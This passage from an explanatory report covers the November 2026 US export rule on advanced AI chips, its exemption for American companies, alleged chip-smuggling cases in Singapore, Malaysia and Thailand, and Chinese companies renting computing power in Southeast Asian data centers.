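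The exemption applies to a particular shipment or transfer and does not stay with the chips. When the cloud company replaces its servers, it can sell the old ones in Malaysia without a license only if the buyer is also American, and it has to file a new report. The rule is less clear if the cloud company sells the whole subsidiary to a Japanese group. The subsidiary still owns the servers and keeps them in place, but its ultimate parent is no longer American. The EAR treat a change of end user within a country as an in-country transfer, and lawyers could argue either way about whether a new parent makes the subsidiary a new end user.

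### An American company in a Malaysian-owned building

Many companies keep their own servers in someone else's data center. The landlord supplies the building, electricity, cooling and guards, and the tenant owns and operates the machines. If the tenant is American, the exemption should apply no matter who owns the building, because the test concerns who receives and uses the chips.

Even if the landlord's staff sign for the servers and install them, the landlord is probably only an intermediary. It would be more than that if it also had the right to rent out the servers' idle time to its own customers, because it would then be using the chips for its own business.

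If a tenant stops paying rent, a Malaysian landlord might seize the tenant's servers to recover the debt. If the landlord then sells them to a Malaysian company or uses them itself, the end user changes and the transfer needs a US license. Landlords and lenders who count on the servers as security would be wise to address this in the contract.

### A Malaysian operator buying chips for an American tenant

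The exemption is most uncertain when a Malaysian operator buys the chips and an American company rents them. Under BIS's wording, the chips seem to be "destined to" the Malaysian operator, which receives and owns them. For the exemption to apply, the American tenant would have to qualify as the end user, which the EAR define as someone who both receives and uses the item.

BIS has long held that cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, which also weakens the tenant's case. If renting computing power does not send the chips to the customer, it is hard to argue that the customer has received them. The November 2026 rule narrows BIS's view but does not entirely overturn it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

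A tenant that leases 500 servers for their whole working life, has sole use of them and controls everything that runs on them could reasonably reply that it is the end user. In ordinary language, the tenant is the user and the operator is closer to a landlord. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering an American consignee *or* end user, so having an American tenant in this position might be enough for the shipment to qualify.

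Until BIS settles the question, it is safer for the supplier to get a license or for the American tenant to buy the servers itself. Buying them turns the arrangement into the previous case. Since the two cases would be treated differently only because of who owns the servers, American tenants have a reason to buy chips they would otherwise have rented.

### An American data center with a Chinese customer

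The exemption lifts only the license requirement based on destination. BIS's new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies applies "wherever located", and BIS mentions no exception for American owners in its summary.

That control applies when a data center provides more than 12 million TPP to or for companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. This is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

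Suppose an American company orders 2,000 H100s for its data center in Johor, and the supplier knows that the company plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a license despite the exemption. Read literally, the control covers all 2,000 chips, because it applies to chips for use in a data center that serves such customers, not just the chips they rent. If the developer rented 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, the supplier could ship without a license.

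The American company might instead provide 500 chips from Johor and 500 from Singapore. Whether this avoids the control depends on how it has connected the two sites. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might combine them, and considers the threshold and the method of combining sites key subjects for public comments.

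If the American company signs up the Chinese developer only after the chips arrive, the company or whoever else makes the transfer needs the license. The supplier's original shipment remains lawful if the supplier did not know about the plan.

### Is it fair to exempt only American companies?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not defend the exemption in its summary, so readers have to infer the reasons partly from the agency's broader aims. BIS said in its press release that the United States wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. The exemption serves that aim by letting American cloud companies continue to expand in a region where American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). But a Malaysian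 company that buys Nvidia chips is adopting American technology too, so the exemption makes more sense as a way to promote American data center operators than American chips.

A better argument for the exemption is that American companies are easier to oversee. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a year before the rule, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, urged the department to help Malaysia screen foreign investment and identify the real owners of companies, so that Malaysian officials could check the country's "numerous new datacenter entities" for Chinese Communist involvement. Cotton was not discussing an exemption, but it can be hard to establish who owns an unfamiliar local company. A large American cloud company has well-known owners, and US investigators can demand its records and prosecute its managers much more easily than they could at a company in Johor.

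An obvious objection to the exemption is that it treats American and other foreign companies unequally. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The objection seems strongest for companies from close US allies such as Japan, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have placed in the same tier as American ones. Now a supplier needs a license to send chips to an established Japanese operator in Johor, just as it does for a newly founded Malaysian company. BIS could still treat the Japanese operator more favorably when reviewing the application, but it has not promised to.

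A related objection is that the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to how well it guards its chips. Cotton suggested measures that would work whoever owned the chips, including software and firmware that make diversion harder, and faster customs clearance for chips with these protections. The letter also cited the Trump administration's plan to explore features that verify a chip's location. The AI Diffusion Rule required even American companies to accept security conditions in return for its most generous treatment. In its summary of the November 2026 exemption, BIS asks for American headquarters and a report but mentions no security standard.

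BIS exempts some shipments to American companies, but its data center control covers American operators that rent out chips. This difference makes some sense because renting chips to Chinese companies was legal and profitable before November, so an honest American company might well have done it. Secretly reselling servers to China was already illegal, and a large cloud company would risk far more than it could gain by doing so. This reasoning holds for the handful of American companies that own most of the world's large data centers, but it is much weaker for a small company that opened an office in Texas last year. The exemption, as BIS summarizes it, has no condition on size or past conduct to distinguish the two.

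## What evidence is there that chips were smuggled through these countries?

There is substantial public evidence that chips were smuggled through Singapore and Malaysia, less evidence for Thailand, and apparently none for Indonesia or Brazil. Most of the evidence consists of accusations that no court has ruled on yet.

Smuggling through these countries is hard to prove because, until November 2026, shipping the chips to them was usually legal in practice. The crime was sending a server on to China or lying about who would use it. The onward trip happens outside the United States, and often outside the country where the buyer placed the order, so investigators in any one country may see only part of the route.

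The table grades the strongest public evidence for each country. A guilty plea counts as a conviction.

| Place | Strongest public evidence of smuggling | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia, country not named | A broker's guilty plea in the US case over Super Micro servers | Conviction |
| Singapore | Singapore's charges against five people and six companies over servers | Charge |
| Malaysia | US charges over shipments through Malaysia, and a Malaysian seizure of 30 servers | Charge |
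| Thailand | US charges over shipments through Thailand | Charge |
| Indonesia | No known smuggling case | None |
| Brazil | No known smuggling case | None |

### Singapore: the Aperia fraud case

Singapore's police began investigating in February 2025, after an anonymous tip that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and perhaps farther. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the tip did not come from any government. The investigation grew to cover 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

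The main defendants ran a group of Singapore companies called Aperia: Alan Wei, the chief executive of Aperia International, Jenny Lim, its chief financial officer, and Aaron Woon, its head of sales. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it bought. A Chinese national, Li Ming, faces similar charges over another company, Luxuriate Your Life. Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that this company would keep the servers and lease them out.

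The police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). They allege that about S$38 million of the money Wei used to buy the house came from crime. The servers were worth far more. In June 2025, Malay Mail (2025), citing Channel News Asia, put the case against Wei, Woon and Li at an estimated US$390 million.

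On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International. Shi faces 41 charges, one for each transaction. The police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If each server held eight chips, as is common, they contained about 7,300 chips in total.

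Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). No court has convicted anyone in the case.

Even convictions would not establish that the chips reached China. Hess describes the defendants as accused of rerouting the servers to China, but the police say the charges concern lies to suppliers and the handling of the proceeds. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as its Ministry of Home Affairs explained in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its prosecutors therefore do not need to show that the servers contained controlled chips or where the servers ended up.

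Singapore's government may not know where the servers ended up. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told reporters in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that officials believed, without being certain, that they might contain items under US export controls. He said Singapore could not see what happened outside its borders and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*).

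The alleged lies are still good circumstantial evidence of diversion. Dell or Super Micro could lawfully have supplied almost any Malaysian company during this period, so a buyer who hid the real user of several hundred million dollars' worth of servers quite possibly did so because US law barred that user from having them. However, dealers sometimes misstate an end user for commercial reasons, such as to get scarce goods sooner.

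### Why Nvidia's Singapore sales do not show smuggling

Some of the early suspicion of Singapore came from Nvidia's accounts. In its annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue, or about $23.7 billion, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but said that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue. In February 2025, Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and that large companies and the government used most of them.

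A billing address only identifies the office that receives the invoice, so it doesn't show that the missing chips went to China. A multinational company might have its Singapore subsidiary pay for all its Asian equipment, or for servers that travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Texas. Nvidia explains in its annual report that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices.

The amount is also too large for smuggling to plausibly explain most of it. At roughly $30,000 per chip, $23.7 billion would buy almost 800,000 chips in one year, more than most people worried about smuggling believe reached China.

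Smuggled chips would not necessarily appear in the Singapore figure either. Aperia allegedly bought complete servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Nvidia would normally have billed the server makers or their contractors for the chips inside, and many of those companies have billing addresses in Taiwan or the United States. The gap could therefore be large or small in a given year regardless of how much smuggling took place. Shipping records for individual orders would be much better evidence.

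### Megaspeed: billions of dollars of chips and no charges

The largest investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Neither the United States nor Singapore has charged it with anything.

According to the official chronology in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation into the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed's premises in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over and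 now leads a criminal investigation.

The handover is disputed. According to 黃's summary of a New York Times report, the Commerce Department stopped its own investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators and told them that a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. Commerce officials deny that anyone senior told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered with their work.

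Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026, the police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore.

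That conclusion does not clear the company. Singapore had asked for information about Super Micro, which supplied servers, but had received little (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). Without a supplier's records, the police could not easily compare what Megaspeed had declared with what it had bought. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six people.

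Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously", that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and that it has hired an American law firm to count all its chips. A complete count would be the most direct answer to the accusation if someone independent checks the serial numbers and confirms the machines work.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said that servers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and that Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes."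 Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

A customer's refusal to open boxes is a good reason to stop selling to it, but it doesn't show what was in them. Large purchases alone also prove little, because a cloud company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers.

### Malaysia: a seizure and several unfinished investigations

Many of the servers in the Singapore cases allegedly went to Malaysia, where much less information is public. Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, imported its own servers and chips for use in data centers where it rented space (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The ministry is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix sent any of the chips on to other countries. It denies ever having cleared either company (Reuters in AsiaOne,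 2026, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*).

Malaysian officials had visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied, but the ministry describes these visits as routine checks. Seeing running servers on a visit shows only that they were there that day. To rule out reexports, inspectors would have to match the serial numbers of the servers on site with those on the import documents.

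Malaysia's police have been investigating broader American allegations since April 2025, under the country's Strategic Trade Act 2010. They are examining whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as fronts, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The tax authority, the central bank and the communications regulator are also involved. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reported that after nineteen months, Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail still declined to say whether the authorities had found supporting evidence.

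The most concrete evidence for Malaysia is a seizure in October 2026. Customs officers found AI chips worth $12 million inside 30 servers and suspected that a smuggling network was using the country as a transit hub, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. A seizure is better evidence than an unexplained invoice because officials have the goods and can trace them. But 30 servers is far fewer than the 917 in the Singapore charges, and the network is only suspected.

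On 19 November, the day the US requirement took effect, a deputy trade minister told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips that had come into or through the country had left again, and whether the shipments broke Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). The review will be difficult because Malaysia does not know who is importing the chips, as the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has admitted (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Without a list of importers, Malaysia can't work out how many chips have gone missing, so the small number of Malaysian cases is weak evidence of how much smuggling there was.

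### US prosecutions: Malaysia, Thailand and an unnamed buyer

The best evidence that smugglers used Southeast Asian companies comes from an American case about Super Micro servers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert US-assembled servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The three are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, who had managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker.

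Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that the paperwork always listed the company as the end user. They allege that servers worth at least $510 million were sent on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that some of the equipment was shipped in unmarked boxes.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes two alleged attempts to deceive inspectors in the case. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors claim that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December 2025, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then allegedly posed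 as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

Sun agreed to plead guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

Sun's plea makes it very likely that the basic scheme existed, particularly as there is a recording. It does not settle the case against Liaw, because a defendant who has agreed to help prosecutors has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. The charges place the buyer in Southeast Asia without naming a country, so the case is strong evidence about the region but much weaker evidence about any one of the five countries.

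In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles accused two people connected with a small California company of illegally exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. The exporters allegedly labeled shipments as bound for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries did not need a license at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left.

Most of the public evidence about Thailand comes from the other case, in Tampa, Florida. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, which, according to prosecutors, had never completed a real estate deal. About 400 A100 chips, enough to fill 50 eight-chip servers, allegedly reached China, and investigators stopped later shipments that included H100s and H200s. Prosecutors traced nearly $4 million in payments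 from China, which makes the case far smaller by value than the Super Micro case.

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, which have led to guilty pleas and judgments, though one court excluded key evidence. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

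These totals are not specific to the five countries. In a Houston case, workers at an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a made-up brand, SANDKYAN, which would have helped hide the goods on any route. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have indicted nine people in a case in which 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips allegedly entered China. In October 2026, American officers arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

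### Indonesia and Brazil

No comparable smuggling case seems to have become public for Indonesia or Brazil. EconoTimes does not mention either country in its account of the alleged routes in the five US prosecutions, and neither has a known equivalent of Singapore's fraud charges or Malaysia's seizure. The main press reports about Indonesia are about Chinese companies lawfully renting chips in data centers there.

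The lack of cases in Indonesia and Brazil is only weak evidence that no chips were smuggled through them. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, and Malaysia found 30 servers because its customs officers looked in the right place. A country where nobody has looked would have no cases either. The US government may have intelligence that it hasn't published. Still, the public evidence doesn't distinguish Indonesia or Brazil from dozens of countries that are not on the list.

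### How many chips did smugglers take to China?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. There was no official count, so they based this range on press reports and other public evidence.

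At the low end of the estimate, smuggled chips would supply one fairly modest data center, while at the high end they would be a major source of computing power for Chinese AI companies. The estimate covers all routes into China and doesn't give separate figures for Malaysia or Singapore.

The criminal cases allow a rough check on the range of estimates. The Malaysian seizure works out to $400,000 per server, or $50,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips. If smugglers moved chips worth several billion dollars, as American prosecutors allege, these cases alone would account for at least several tens of thousands of chips. This gives some reason to doubt the lowest estimates, though the cases cover several years and prosecutors' totals may include goods that never reached China.

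In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls that spring. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. At $50,000 per chip, $1 billion is about 20,000 chips in three months, or 80,000 a year if the pace had continued. This is below the think tank's median estimate but well within its range. The newspaper counted only sales it could find, so the real number could easily be higher.

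Smugglers have probably taken at least tens of thousands of chips to China, and quite possibly more than a hundred thousand. Any much more exact figure is a guess, and the share that passed through the five countries is even less certain.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia long doubted that large-scale smuggling was happening. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. Two months later, the company argued that building data centers from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia services and supports only authorized products.

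The weight of AI servers is not a good reason to doubt that they are smuggled. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and freight companies move heavier things every day. The alleged smugglers in the Singapore and Super Micro cases bought servers openly and had them delivered. The lack of support for smuggled chips is a better reason for doubt, because a large cluster needs maintenance. But it only makes smuggled chips worth less to a buyer than legal ones, and a Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips legally may accept that.

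In December 2025, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using chips that smugglers had installed in data centers abroad, shown to inspectors, and then dismantled and taken to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "farfetched". American prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that Sun and others were moving serial number stickers that same month to deceive inspectors.

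On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted anything.

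In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Korea Times reported that Nvidia's top lawyer had given lawmakers contradictory testimony the day before.

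Jensen Huang said the smuggling happens far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". That fits the Aperia and Super Micro cases, in which the accused allegedly deceived server makers or worked with people inside them. It also means Nvidia was poorly placed to rule out smuggling in 2025, because it often did not know who ended up with its chips.

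## How do Chinese companies use data centers in these countries, and what does the rule do about it?

Chinese companies use advanced American chips in Southeast Asia mainly by renting them, which was generally legal until November 2026. Unlike a smuggled server, which has to be brought into China, a rented server stays in the data center where the supplier lawfully sent it. The customer sends programs and data over a network, the chips run the programs, and the results go back to the customer's engineers in Beijing or elsewhere.

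BIS has separate controls for chip diversion and remote rental, which press coverage has sometimes confused. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* described the license requirement for the five countries as a way to stop Chinese customers from using data centers there remotely. BIS justifies that requirement by the risk of diversion, and its rental control applies in every country.

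### Why was renting allowed?

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes similar reasoning about software. BIS did not consider it an "export" when a foreigner used a program on an American server, so long as the user couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Someone who rents an H100 likewise receives only the results of its calculations.

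For AI developers, renting a chip is almost as good as owning it, because they normally work on a distant cluster even when their own company owns it. By 2026 a Chinese company could rent better chips than it could buy. The US government barred sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese customers and reportedly capped H200 licenses at 75,000 chips per customer, but it set no such limit on renting either chip, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). TechSpot reported that a data center executive in Singapore called renting abroad "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a lawful arrangement.

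A data center with a Chinese parent company needed a license for its chips. In May 2025, BIS also warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies to use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither restriction applied to ordinary commercial rentals from Malaysian or Indonesian owners. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, called such rentals "not clandestine or illicit".

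In the November 2026 rule, BIS casts some doubt on the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about these projects "significant but contestable." The dispute matters to operators because BIS can penalize past violations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could argue that the older license requirement already applied when an operator bought servers to order for a single Chinese tenant, because that requirement covers chips "for" companies headquartered in China. BIS's description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" fits that argument. The operators have a good reply, because BIS had told the industry since 2009 that cloud computing was outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it would hardly have needed a new control if the old one already covered rentals.

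### Which rentals are publicly known?

Most of the detailed cases come from the Wall Street Journal, which relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the deals. The table lists the deals reported in the five countries, leaving out any where the type of chip is unknown.

| Country | Chinese customer | Owner of the chips | Chips | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Nvidia H100s, number not public | Rented since February 2025 |
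| Malaysia | ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 Nvidia B200s | Planned as of March 2026 |
| Indonesia | INF Tech | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Installed by October 2025 |
| Indonesia | ByteDance | Not public | More than 7,000 Nvidia B200s | In talks |

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, has by far the largest of these arrangements. Its planned installation in Malaysia would have about 500 Blackwell systems and probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Tanna and Christy report for Reuters that Aolani, the company ordering the hardware, was operating only about $100 million worth at the time. A company that size would be unlikely to order 25 times as much without a committed customer, so the plan probably depended on ByteDance.

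Investors including K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture capital firm, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them. This mattered legally because a sale to ByteDance would have required a license.

The Decoder reports that ByteDance wants the chips to do AI research outside China and serve customers worldwide. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has large AI teams in Singapore and the United States, so it would probably rent some computing power overseas even if it could buy any chip it wanted in China.

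An Nvidia spokesperson defended the Aolani deal by saying that the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design". That is partly true. BIS knew in 2023 that Chinese companies were using foreign data centers, and it chose to restrict only data centers with Chinese parent companies. But the result was also at least partly due to BIS's 2009 opinion, which it wrote long before anyone trained a large language model and had not revised.

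In the Indonesian case, the supplier helped arrange the rental. Aivres, a California company that builds Nvidia servers, found a customer for the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, the Shanghai startup INF Tech, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Indosat waited until INF Tech signed a contract, then bought 32 racks with 72 chips each from Aivres for about $100 million. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health, and says that it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

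Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the deal was legal. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says the servers went to China, which would have made the deal a smuggling case. This appears to be a mistake, since Tom's Hardware reports that they are at Indosat's site in Jakarta.

Other reports are less specific. The Carnegie Endowment says Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models. TechSpot writes that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, sold computing capacity across the region to large Chinese technology companies.

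No public case in Thailand or Brazil seems to be as well documented as these. TikTok has announced large data center investments in both countries, but an investment announcement does not show which chips a data center will use or whether Chinese developers will train models on them.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. King estimates that they rent the equivalent of between 670,000 and 9 million H100s worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit work by an H100's. By this measure, a B200 equals a little more than two H100s, and ByteDance's planned installation in Malaysia equals roughly 80,000.

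The upper end of King's range, unlike the lower end, measures all the computing power that anyone could rent commercially, so Chinese companies certainly use much less. King starts with the equivalent of about 20 million H100s sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out leaves about 16 million. Subtracting those that leading American AI companies use leaves about 11 million, and a further adjustment brings the total to 9 million.

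The lower figure is based on rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the real number is probably close to it. It could be too low, because reporters miss deals, or too high, if companies never completed some planned installations. King also cites an estimate of about 1 million by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. Even 670,000 would increase the computing power available to Chinese companies by about 60 percent.

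Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, which is coincidentally close to the 670,000 figure. Both numbers are very uncertain, but they give no reason to treat either route as minor.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst also estimated how much computing power China needs. The result, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is close to a colleague's count of 2.7 million available, which included rented chips. But the analyst assumed that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment. At 30 percent the estimate falls to 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it rises to 5.6 million. With that much uncertainty, the two figures could match even if the count were off by all the rented chips in King's lower estimate.

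None of these estimates gives a figure for the five countries. Malaysia probably has a large share of the rentals, given the size of ByteDance's plans there, but some are outside the five countries. In December 2025, for example, the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### What does the new control on data centers cover?

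BIS restricts rental by controlling the hardware, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

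This is an end-use control, so it depends on what someone will do with the chips, and therefore on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Aivres would have needed a license under the new control in the Indonesian case, because it had found the Chinese customer itself and could not have claimed ignorance. A supplier to a general cloud company with thousands of customers may not know who will use the chips. But BIS expects suppliers to investigate their customers, so a supplier that avoids asking takes a risk.

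The location of the person using the chips makes no difference. ByteDance could not avoid the control by having its Singapore engineers use the Malaysian chips, because their employer has its headquarters in China. An engineer in Shanghai who works for a Malaysian bank would not trigger it. The control also covers "indirect" access, so it applies when a Chinese developer rents the chips through a Malaysian reseller, provided that the supplier or operator knows about the arrangement.

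If a data center passes the threshold only after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the license, because a change in an item's use can count as an in-country transfer even if the item never moves. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current owner bought the servers secondhand and had no part in the original shipment.

A manufacturer also cannot avoid the control by building an American chip into a mostly foreign product. The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made goods if American parts make up only a small share of their value. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has ruled out this "de minimis" exemption when someone knows the chips are for a data center above the threshold.

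### How many chips does it take to reach the threshold?

TPP combines a chip's speed with the bit length of its calculations, so it takes fewer chips of each new generation to reach 12 million TPP. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 335 |
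| GB200 version, in racks of 72 | 40,000 | 300, or just over four racks |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000, depending on the version | 200 to 220 |

All the Blackwell deals described above are far over the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would come to more than 100 times the threshold.

A customer just below the limit could still do serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s running without interruption would take about five months to match that. ChinaTalk suspects the true total was 50% higher, which would take nearly eight months. AI has advanced so quickly since then that such a small cluster would probably be much too slow to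 train a leading model in late 2026, but a developer could use it to adapt existing models or run them for customers.

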